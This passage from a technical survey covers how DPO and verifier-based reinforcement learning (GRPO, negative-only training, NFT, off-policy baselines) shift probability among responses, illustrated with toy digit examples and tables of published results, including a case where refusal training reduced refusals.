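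To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a larger gain than SFT had produced for its own demonstrations. They suggest that such sharp predictions could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. However, they measured the predictions along the text of the preferred response, so the result doesn't show what the model writes when it generates on its own.

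They also found that the decline was worse when the model had more SFT before DPO. This fits the explanation, since SFT makes predictions sharper and leaves rejected responses less likely.

### When the preferred answer loses

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Squeezing can cause displacement, but so can another mechanism.

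With independent logits and one-token answers, displacement can't occur. In the toy example, a small DPO step always makes the preferred digit more likely. Razin and colleagues tested real models in the same situation, training each on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs:

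| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes (lower case) |

The last case is harmless. In the other three, the preferred and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

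This happens because a language model's logits aren't independent. The network turns the prefix into a list of numbers $h$, called the hidden embedding, and each token's logit is the inner product of $h$ with a vector for that token. Training on a pair moves $h$ in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points in that direction.

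A one-dimensional example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the vectors are just positions on a scale of agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +2, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The direction from Never to No is towards agreement. If $h$ moves one unit that way, the logit of No falls by 1, that of Never falls by 2 and that of Yes *rises* by 2. No now has a probability of 0.45, Never 0.02 and Yes 0.53. No has gained on Never, so the DPO loss has improved, but the most likely answer is now Yes. (In training, the token vectors change too, which this example ignores.)

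#### Finding the harmful pairs

Longer responses bring in the hidden embeddings at every position. If a preferred and a rejected response produce similar embeddings, the downward pushes on one also reach the other. From a simplified model of training, Razin and colleagues derive a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

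Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred and rejected responses, respectively. A high score means that the downward push is likely to outweigh the upward one. Calculating the score takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the decline. However, the score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so length may account for some of its success. For filtering data, they use a version that corrects for length.

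#### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most serious case involved safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and sampled two responses to each prompt from the model they were training. They ranked refusals above answers and used a reward model to choose between responses of the same type. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates also fell similarly on new prompts.

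For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". But training only on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced refusals, so directly lowering the probability of refusals can't fully explain the drop.

The size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the training settings. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DPO for one epoch on the same Gemma model and benchmark, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell only from 80.5% to 77.0%.

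### Remedies and their evidence

#### Training on both responses first

If pushing down unlikely text causes squeezing, one answer is to make the rejected text more likely beforehand. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT for two epochs on both the preferred and the rejected responses, followed by ordinary DPO. The baseline had SFT on the preferred responses only. Two language models judged which version wrote better answers, and the win rates of the new version were:

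| DPO epochs | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new version was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, as expected. Other responses also lost probability more slowly. The judges disagree about the size of the benefit, and some of the gain could come from extra training, because the new version saw twice as many responses during SFT. The method makes sense when the rejected response is merely the weaker of two decent answers. If it is dangerous or false, the developer would be teaching the model text that DPO then has to remove.

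#### Sampling pairs from the current model

Responses that the model has just written are usually much more probable under it than text from elsewhere. Pushing them down should then resemble pushing down 2 in the table, which spreads probability out. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a reason why on-policy DPO often works better, but their experiments use fixed pairs. (A later section compares the two on new tasks.)

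Sampling responses from the model doesn't prevent pairs that are too alike, and it can produce more of them. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the model that DPO started from. A developer who samples pairs should still check that the two responses differ in the quality that matters.

#### Filtering the pairs or adding an SFT term

On the refusal data, Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by adding an SFT term on the preferred response. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Training on a separate set of responses with human labels also avoided the problem. These tests measured only refusals, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

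An SFT term protects the one response that somebody wrote down, partly by making other good responses less likely. The refusal rate doesn't measure this effect. In the toy example, adding a full SFT step on 8 to the DPO step raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.860 to 0.877, but it lowers the probability of 2, another correct answer, from 0.40 to 0.26.

#### Giving rejected responses less weight

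Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, studied pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written. Their method, REDI, drops the reference model and DPO's changing weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = -\frac{\log\pi(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y^-\mid x)}{|y^-|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With $\alpha = 1$ this is a linear loss, and the proof that linear SPIN matches SFT doesn't apply, because the rejected responses don't come from the current model. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the value they recommend, the loss equals 0.8 times the equal-weight loss plus 0.2 times a length-averaged SFT loss. Unequal weights are therefore another way of adding an SFT term.

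Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B first went through three epochs of SFT on correct solutions, then one epoch of training on 53,000 pairs. The table includes SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the output's length and needs no reference model.

| Training | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| SFT, three epochs | 41.9% |
| + DPO | 47.2% |
| + SimPO | 47.2% |
| + equal weights (α = 1) | 47.7% |
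| + REDI (α = 0.8) | 48.3% |

The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the advantage of unequal over equal weights is uncertain. The gain over the first row overstates the value of the rejected solutions, because plain SFT for five epochs reached 45.8%. Starting from that stronger model, REDI raised the average to 49.5%, which is better evidence that training on the rejected solutions helped.

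The clearer benefit is stability. With equal weights and a high learning rate, accuracy on MATH500 reached about 81% and then collapsed. At the same learning rate, REDI learned as fast and didn't collapse. DPO showed a similar trade-off, since a small $\beta$ gave the highest peak accuracy but also led to collapse at a high learning rate. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 or 0.2 reduced the best accuracy, so the rejected solutions need a substantial weight.

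REDI applies the same discount to every rejected response. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, reduce the weight only for responses that are already unlikely. They multiply the rejected response's term in the DPO margin by

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is its average log-probability per token, and $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ and $\tau$ set where and how sharply the weight drops. With the floor at $\log 0.1$ and $\tau$ at 0.5, a rejected 2 in the toy example gets a weight of 0.94 and a rejected 7 gets 0.20. This restores the useful property of the unlikelihood penalty, whose push fades as the token becomes rare.

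With a 72-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, the full method scored 89.6% on MMBench, a set of questions about images, compared with 86.2% for SFT and 84.9% for both DPO and the base model. The method also changes the SFT stage, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight. Zhang and colleagues' account of that stage is also inconsistent. They describe a constraint that keeps rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, but their formula penalises the model when those responses are too likely.

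#### Sharpness-aware updates

Luo and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimisation, which changes the parameter updates but not the data or the loss. Each update first moves the parameters a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss changes slowly. In their analysis, the effect of training against a rejected answer grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and the method slows that growth.

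Doing this for all parameters nearly doubles the computation. Luo and colleagues do it only for the output layer, which adds 2–3% to training time. In their runs on real models, the probability of the preferred responses rose, and the probability of the model's most confident response stopped growing.

They compared Pythia-2.8B models on dialogue (Anthropic-HH) and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

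| Training | HH, win rate against SFT | HH, against preferred response | TL;DR, against SFT | TL;DR, against preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 56.4% | 84.2% | 34.8% |
| Sharpness-aware DPO | 72.3% | 60.5% | 89.6% | 36.6% |

These figures are for the best of three values of $\rho$. With either of the other two, the method did worse than plain DPO in the first and last columns, so the small gains there may partly reflect the choice of $\rho$. On the refusal task, the method raised the rate on training prompts from DPO's 77.0% to 81.4%, just above the starting model's rate. Combined with CHES filtering, it reached 93.2%, compared with 84.6% for filtering alone, so the two remedies seem to complement each other.

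### What to log during preference training

The preference loss can improve in every one of these failures, because it depends only on the *difference* between two log-probabilities. In the No and Never example, a developer who watched only the loss and the margin would see a successful run. The probe responses and graded samples recommended for SFT are just as useful here, provided the probes include responses with the opposite meaning to the preferred one. On both training pairs and held-out ones, it is also worth recording:

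- the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses as separate curves
- the log-probability of the model's top choice at each position along the preferred response
- the size of each parameter update.

The curves are most informative in combination:

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | Training works as intended | Continue while the grades improve |
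| Both fall slowly, grades hold or improve | Probably benign displacement | Continue, but check other good responses |
| Both fall, the top choice climbs steeply | Squeezing | Fresh pairs, or less weight on unlikely rejected responses |
| Preferred falls, a response with the opposite meaning rises | Catastrophic displacement | Remove pairs that are too alike |
| Both plunge, the update size surges, accuracy drops | Collapse | Return to an earlier version and lower the learning rate or the weight on rejected responses |

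The last pattern in the table comes from the runs of Xu and colleagues, where it appeared in every collapse they describe. A run can look excellent until shortly before it collapses. Among the runs with equal weights, the one that learned fastest later collapsed. Saving versions often is therefore even more useful here than in SFT. A wide margin on the training pairs doesn't help in choosing which version to keep, because it can occur with any pattern in the table.

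## Scoring several sampled outputs against one another

A preference pair compares only two outputs, which is why DPO training on 8 and 3 did not eliminate the wrong answer 7. With a verifier, a developer can score every output the model samples. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of outputs that scored higher than usual and lowers the probability of those that scored lower.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

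For one prompt, the quantity to increase is the expected reward, $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward leaves this average unchanged, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero. (The same identity cancelled the rejected samples in linear SPIN.) So

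$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

For a one-token response, the derivative for the logit of token $k$ works out as $p_k(r_k - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. In the even-digit example, $\bar r$ is 0.80, and one step of size 1 compares with SFT as follows:

| | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
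| Change in logit, SFT on 8 | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.90 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.806 |
| Change in logit, policy gradient | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.825 |
| Probability after policy gradient | 0.419 | 0.308 | 0.099 | 0.129 | 0.046 | |

The logits of the right answers now all rise, and only those of the wrong answers fall. The changes are much smaller than under SFT, but accuracy improves more because none of them lowers a right answer's logit. However, the *probability* of 8 falls slightly, from 0.100 to 0.099, because common right answers gain the most, as they did under 1–0 REINFORCE.

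The baseline matters because training uses a limited number of samples. Without a baseline, sampling a 4 lowers the logit of 2 by 0.40, although both answers are right. A baseline of 0.80 reduces that drop to 0.08. For a single sample, it also reduces the sum of the variances of the five logit changes from 0.48 to 0.13.

### How GRPO uses a group of samples

GRPO estimates the baseline from the group itself. It samples several responses to one prompt and gives each the advantage

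$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the toy model samples 2, 2, 4 and 3. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.577, and the 3 gets −1.732.

Averaged over the group, the logit of 2 rises by 0.29, that of 4 rises by 0.14 and that of 3 falls by 0.43. The logits of 8 and 7 don't change. Each sample contributes a small change to them through the softmax, but these changes cancel because the advantages sum to zero. One step of size 1 raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.869. It also lowers the probability of 8 to 0.089, because the higher logits of 2 and 4 increase the softmax denominator.

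In longer responses, the cancellation holds only where the whole group shares a prefix. Once the responses diverge, the squeezing effect can occur, as it does in DPO. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a solution contains nine sound steps and one mistaken step, GRPO lowers the probability of all ten steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare reinforcement learning methods by the total weight they give to correct samples and to incorrect ones. If $s$ is the share of correct samples for a prompt, both totals are proportional to $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ under GRPO and to $s(1-s)$ under Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean. A prompt with one correct sample out of 16 therefore counts 48% as much as a prompt with eight under GRPO, but only 23% as much under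 Dr. GRPO.

GRPO often makes several updates on one batch of samples, which become outdated as the model changes. To limit the resulting error, it tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. With the common limit of 0.2, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once the ratio passes 1.2 and stops lowering it once the ratio drops below 0.8.

### Groups that are all right or all wrong

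If every response in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. In the toy example, 41% of groups of four contain only right answers. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain only wrong answers. The same percentage contain only right answers if it solves the problem 99% of the time.

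As training improves the model, groups in which every sample is correct become more common. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs with eight samples per problem. The share of problems with at least seven correct samples rose from 16% to 64%.

A common remedy is to drop uninformative groups and fill the batch with other prompts. This saves computation on the update but not on sampling, because a group is only known to be uninformative after the verifier has scored it. Larger groups help with hard problems, but at a 1% success rate it takes 69 samples to have an even chance of at least one success. The theory in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also favours taking more samples where success is rare, but this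 was not tested because it required too much computation.

A group of samples that are all wrong still contains information, but GRPO discards it when it subtracts the mean reward. Suppose the prompt is "Give one digit above 6", where only 7 and 8 are right, and the model samples 2, 2, 4 and 3. If each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 with no baseline, one step of size 1 raises accuracy from 0.150 to 0.167. Such updates raise accuracy on average, but a single group can lower it, as four samples of 3 would here through the squeezing effect.

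Chen and colleagues tested this by training only on problems where all eight samples were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to reduce pass@256, and the reduction grew with the number of successes.

### Training on successes or failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of the signal. One version of training used only the model's correct samples and raised their probability. The other used only the wrong samples and lowered theirs. Both drew eight fresh responses per problem from the 7,500 MATH training problems. The main results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

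| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@8 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct samples only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

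Training on wrong samples alone came within a point of GRPO at a single attempt and kept the base model's pass@256 on MATH. Training on correct samples alone also improved the single attempt, but it fell below the base model from four attempts onwards. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points at pass@256.)

The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without long reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues trained it with reasoning switched off. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the original model reaches with reasoning on. Positive-only training didn't improve the model. Zhu and colleagues also ran the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and drew the same overall conclusion from all three models.

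#### The gradient explanation

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by how one sample changes the logits. Raising the probability of a sampled right answer also lowers the probability of other right answers, as SFT does. When training instead lowers the probability of a sampled wrong answer, the other answers gain in proportion to their current probabilities, so those that were already likely gain the most. Negative-only training also stops updating the model on a problem once the model no longer gets it wrong.

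This explanation is correct for a single sample, but it is incomplete. Positive-only training gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers 0, which is the policy gradient with a baseline of 0. Negative-only training gives them weights of 0 and −1, which is the policy gradient with a baseline of 1. On fresh samples, the baseline doesn't affect the average update, so both methods change the toy logits by the same average amounts (+0.08, +0.06, +0.02, −0.12 and −0.04).

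Positive-only training is noisier on the even-digit prompt, where the variances of the logit changes for one sample add up to 0.48, compared with 0.18 for negative-only training. Much of the noise in positive-only training arises because raising the logit of one right answer lowers those of the others. If a group is 2, 2, 4 and 2, positive-only training raises the logit of 2 by 0.35 and lowers that of 8 by 0.10, while GRPO and negative-only training leave the logits unchanged. Over many batches, such chance updates can eliminate right answers.

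The order reverses on "Give one digit above 6", which the base model gets right only 15% of the time. The values are 0.15 for positive-only training and 0.53 for negative-only. This suggests that negative-only training did well partly because Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved most MATH problems. Zhu and colleagues note that they focused on Qwen models with strong prior knowledge, so the prediction for weaker models is still untested.

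Factors other than noise may also have contributed. Zhu and colleagues made at least four updates per batch, so most updates used samples from a slightly earlier version of the model. Their loss also averages over the tokens in each response, so the identity behind the baseline is no longer exact when responses differ in length.

#### Too much negative training

Performance under negative-only training declined after hundreds of updates. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives each right answer a reward of 0.1 and each wrong one −1. Performance with this method didn't show the same decline.

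Decugis and colleagues offer a possible reason for the decline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B (after SFT on reasoning traces) and a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 25,000 programming problems, varying the weight of failures. Heavier penalties led to fast early progress, but later the reward and pass@100 fell. Most of the change to the network's output layer lay along a single direction. Programs fail in many different ways, so the effects of penalizing them mostly cancel out, leaving a general push away from text that isn't code. Reinforcing successes more strongly instead caused a rapid loss of entropy.

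### Supervised learning with failures included

Rejection sampling uses only correct samples to train the model towards $p_C$, the closest always-correct distribution. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2025) shows how to reach the same target from incorrect samples.

The sampling model $p$ is a mixture of its right and wrong answers. If it succeeds with probability $s$, then $p = s\,p_C + (1-s)\,p_W$, where $p_W$ is the distribution of its wrong answers. A model $\pi$ that is meant to match $p_C$ therefore also implies a model of the wrong answers, $(p - s\pi)/(1-s)$. Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) trains $\pi$ on right answers and the implied model on wrong ones, both by maximum likelihood. With $R = \pi(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x)$, the loss is

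$$-\log R \;\text{ if } y \text{ is right}, \qquad -\log \frac{1 - sR}{1-s} \;\text{ if } y \text{ is wrong}.$$

In the toy example, $s$ is 0.8, so at the first step NFT pushes a wrong answer down four times as strongly as it pushes a right one up. Once training has halved the wrong answer's probability, the downward push is 0.67 times that upward push, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the probability falls. This shrinking gives NFT the same safeguard as the unlikelihood penalty.

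On fresh samples, NFT and GRPO have the same gradient. NFT weights each prompt by $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, where $s$ is the share of right answers. A right answer then counts $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$. For the group 2, 2, 4 and 3, where $s$ is 0.75, these values are 0.577 and −1.732, the same as GRPO's advantages. The methods differ only on older samples, where GRPO cuts off the gradient at its clipping limit and NFT reduces it gradually.

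The experiments used 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over six tests. The table includes DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO that also drops uninformative groups.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Correct samples only | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 49.5% | – |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

Correct samples alone account for almost 80% of the gain on the larger model. The remaining gap of 6.4 points is probably an upper estimate of what the incorrect samples added, since NFT also gave more weight to hard problems, while the version trained only on correct samples weighted all problems equally. Entropy tended to fall when training used only correct samples and to rise under NFT and DAPO.

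### Why failures from old samples are risky

The baseline drops out of the average only when the samples come from the current model. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens when they come from a fixed older policy $\mu$ and training continues to the end. For independent logits and a baseline $b$ below the old policy's average reward $\bar r_\mu$, the model converges to

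$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\big[\mu(y)\,(r(y) - b) - \tau\big]_+}{\bar r_\mu - b},$$

where negative values become zero and the constant $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the toy base model as the old policy, this gives:

| Baseline | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0, training is SFT on the correct samples and preserves their proportions. As the baseline rises, the incorrect samples count for more and correct answers disappear. At 0.80, the average reward, only the most common correct answer remains. On average, the first update is the same with old samples as with fresh ones, but old samples give the model the same five pushes at every step, however rare the incorrect answers have become.

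When the baseline is above the average reward, what the model converges to depends on where it starts. At a baseline of 0.90, a model that already strongly favours 7, a wrong answer, can converge to it. Arnal and colleagues prove that training with a baseline below the average always improves on the old policy, although a very low baseline makes learning slow. They therefore recommend a cautious baseline when training on old samples, and their experiments with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models support this.

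*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) offers another explanation for why a lower baseline is safer. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to every advantage, which amounts to adding an SFT term on all outputs sampled from the old policy, whether correct or incorrect. This term keeps the model close to the outputs it is trained on.

Independent evidence is mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that, when trained on old samples, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% across seven mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 46.4%. Asymmetric REINFORCE was 9 points ahead on MATH500 but 4 points behind on AIME 2025. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux (2025) finds that keeping old failed samples improves accuracy if training handles them properly.

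Weighted-REINFORCE seems to contradict this advice, but the two recommendations concern different samples. Apart from a constant scaling factor, its rewards of 0.1 and −1 are equivalent to using a baseline of 0.91, which is above the average reward for most problems. Such a strong negative signal can work when the model has just written the failures, but the longer a developer reuses a batch, the less weight its failures should have.

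### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Every method here starts from outputs the model can already sample, so reinforcement learning might only make existing solutions more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier, on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

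The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps models find known solutions more efficiently but doesn't teach them new reasoning.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is almost impossible. The trained model's lower entropy explains only part of the result. Raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead.

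The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with each of six algorithms and subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The gap ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points. But a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that demonstrations can add abilities that sampling-based training doesn't.

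Their evidence that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model is weaker. It rests on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, measured on 16 solutions to each of two problems. The base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same perplexity as its own more typical ones. But one improbable token barely changes an average, even if it is a crucial step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, lowering one token's probability from near 1 to one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4% but makes the solution a million times less likely to be sampled.

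#### What the replies found

Chen et al. (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in standard reinforcement learning, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable as training went on, so pass@256 fell overall despite the gains.

Those gains don't prove that training created a new ability. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate to one in ten, a user gets a solution that was practically out of reach, but a strict critic can still call the change sharpening because the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

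The dispute also depends on whether "new" refers to steps or to whole solutions. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, each with a probability of 0.2 under the base model. The model would produce the whole solution about once in ten million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model produces it about 35% of the time, although the base model could already produce every step. According to a formal result cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), no algorithm of this kind can progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. That limit matters less when progress on one problem transfers to another.

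The same survey concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens the model where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) leans towards the view that it only sharpens. It found that training changed the final output distribution but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. On balance, the evidence for lost coverage in ordinary training runs is strong, but the claim that reinforcement learning *can't* go beyond the base model is much less secure because it is based on moderately sized open models and particular training recipes.

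### Keeping rare solutions alive

Much of the lost coverage comes from training too long on problems the model has already solved. In the 20-epoch run by Chen and colleagues, the average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% after the fifth epoch, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They compared several remedies, all starting from Weighted-REINFORCE with a reward of 0.3 for right answers:

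| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Stop after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skip problems with 6 or more of 8 right | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Bayesian boundary gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

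So a strong negative signal alone doesn't prevent the loss. Bayesian boundary gating weights each problem by how much a higher success rate is expected to improve pass@k. In the experiments, a problem with no successes in eight samples gets a weight of 6.0, a problem with one success gets 2.1, and problems with four or more are excluded. On these two tests, gating preserved the base model's coverage but hardly extended it. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. Early stopping is far simpler and recovers much of the loss.

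*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also identifies rarely solved problems as the fragile ones, but its method keeps the model close to the base distribution on those prompts and sharpens only where correct answers are already common. Gating instead concentrates training on the rarely solved problems. Staying close to the base distribution seems the more cautious choice when the model already finds a rare solution, while training puts less existing ability at risk on problems with no observed success.

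FADE, a method from Decugis and colleagues, starts training by weighting successes and failures equally and favouring hard problems, then shifts towards suppressing failures and favouring problems of medium difficulty. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting did.

### What to log

The pass@k test for lost variety after SFT also works during reinforcement learning if the developer repeats it at regular intervals and measures both pass@1 and pass@k for a large k, such as 128 or 256. The large-k measurement can run less often because it needs many samples. If pass@1 has levelled off and pass@256 is falling, further training on the same problems is probably doing harm. A list of which problems the model has become able to solve and which it no longer solves will show changes that the average hides.

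The share of uninformative groups shows how much of the sampling budget produces no update. Developers should count all-right and all-wrong groups separately because they need different remedies. Many all-right groups mean the problems have become too easy for the model, so the developer should remove the easy ones or stop training. Many all-wrong groups call for easier problems, larger groups, a penalty that doesn't subtract the group mean, or demonstrations.

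Recording entropy at every update takes little compute, and a sudden fall is a reason to check pass@k immediately. Entropy can't replace that check, though, because Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between entropy and pass@100 across their methods, and entropy can stay high because a model's wording or mistakes vary.

It also helps to log the average age of the samples, measured in updates since the model generated them, and the share of tokens that hit GRPO's ratio limit. If both rise before accuracy drops, the developer should sample more often or reduce the weight of failures. The verifier should record format errors separately from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that a more lenient rule for locating the final answer raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, so part of an early gain in reward may come only from the model learning where to put its answer.

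## Measuring what the model forgets

Two training methods can reach the same score on a new task and still produce very different models. Measuring how much each model has forgotten of earlier tasks shows what else the training changed, which helps to tell the training signals apart.

In the even-digit example, SFT on the demonstration 8 leaves the model with probability 0.96 on 8 and 0.01 on each of the other digits. A second model could keep the base model's proportions among the even digits, with 0.49 on 2, 0.37 on 4, 0.12 on 8 and 0.02 on the odd digits together. Both models are right 98% of the time, but the KL divergence KL(base ‖ model) is 2.76 for the SFT model and 0.30 for the second.

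Suppose an old task is "Give one digit below 5", and the base model gives 2 and 4 a probability of 0.30 each, 3 a probability of 0.20, and 7 and 8 a probability of 0.10 each. It is then right 80% of the time. If half of every logit change on the even-digit prompt carries over to this task, accuracy falls to 30% for the first model and rises to 84% for the second.

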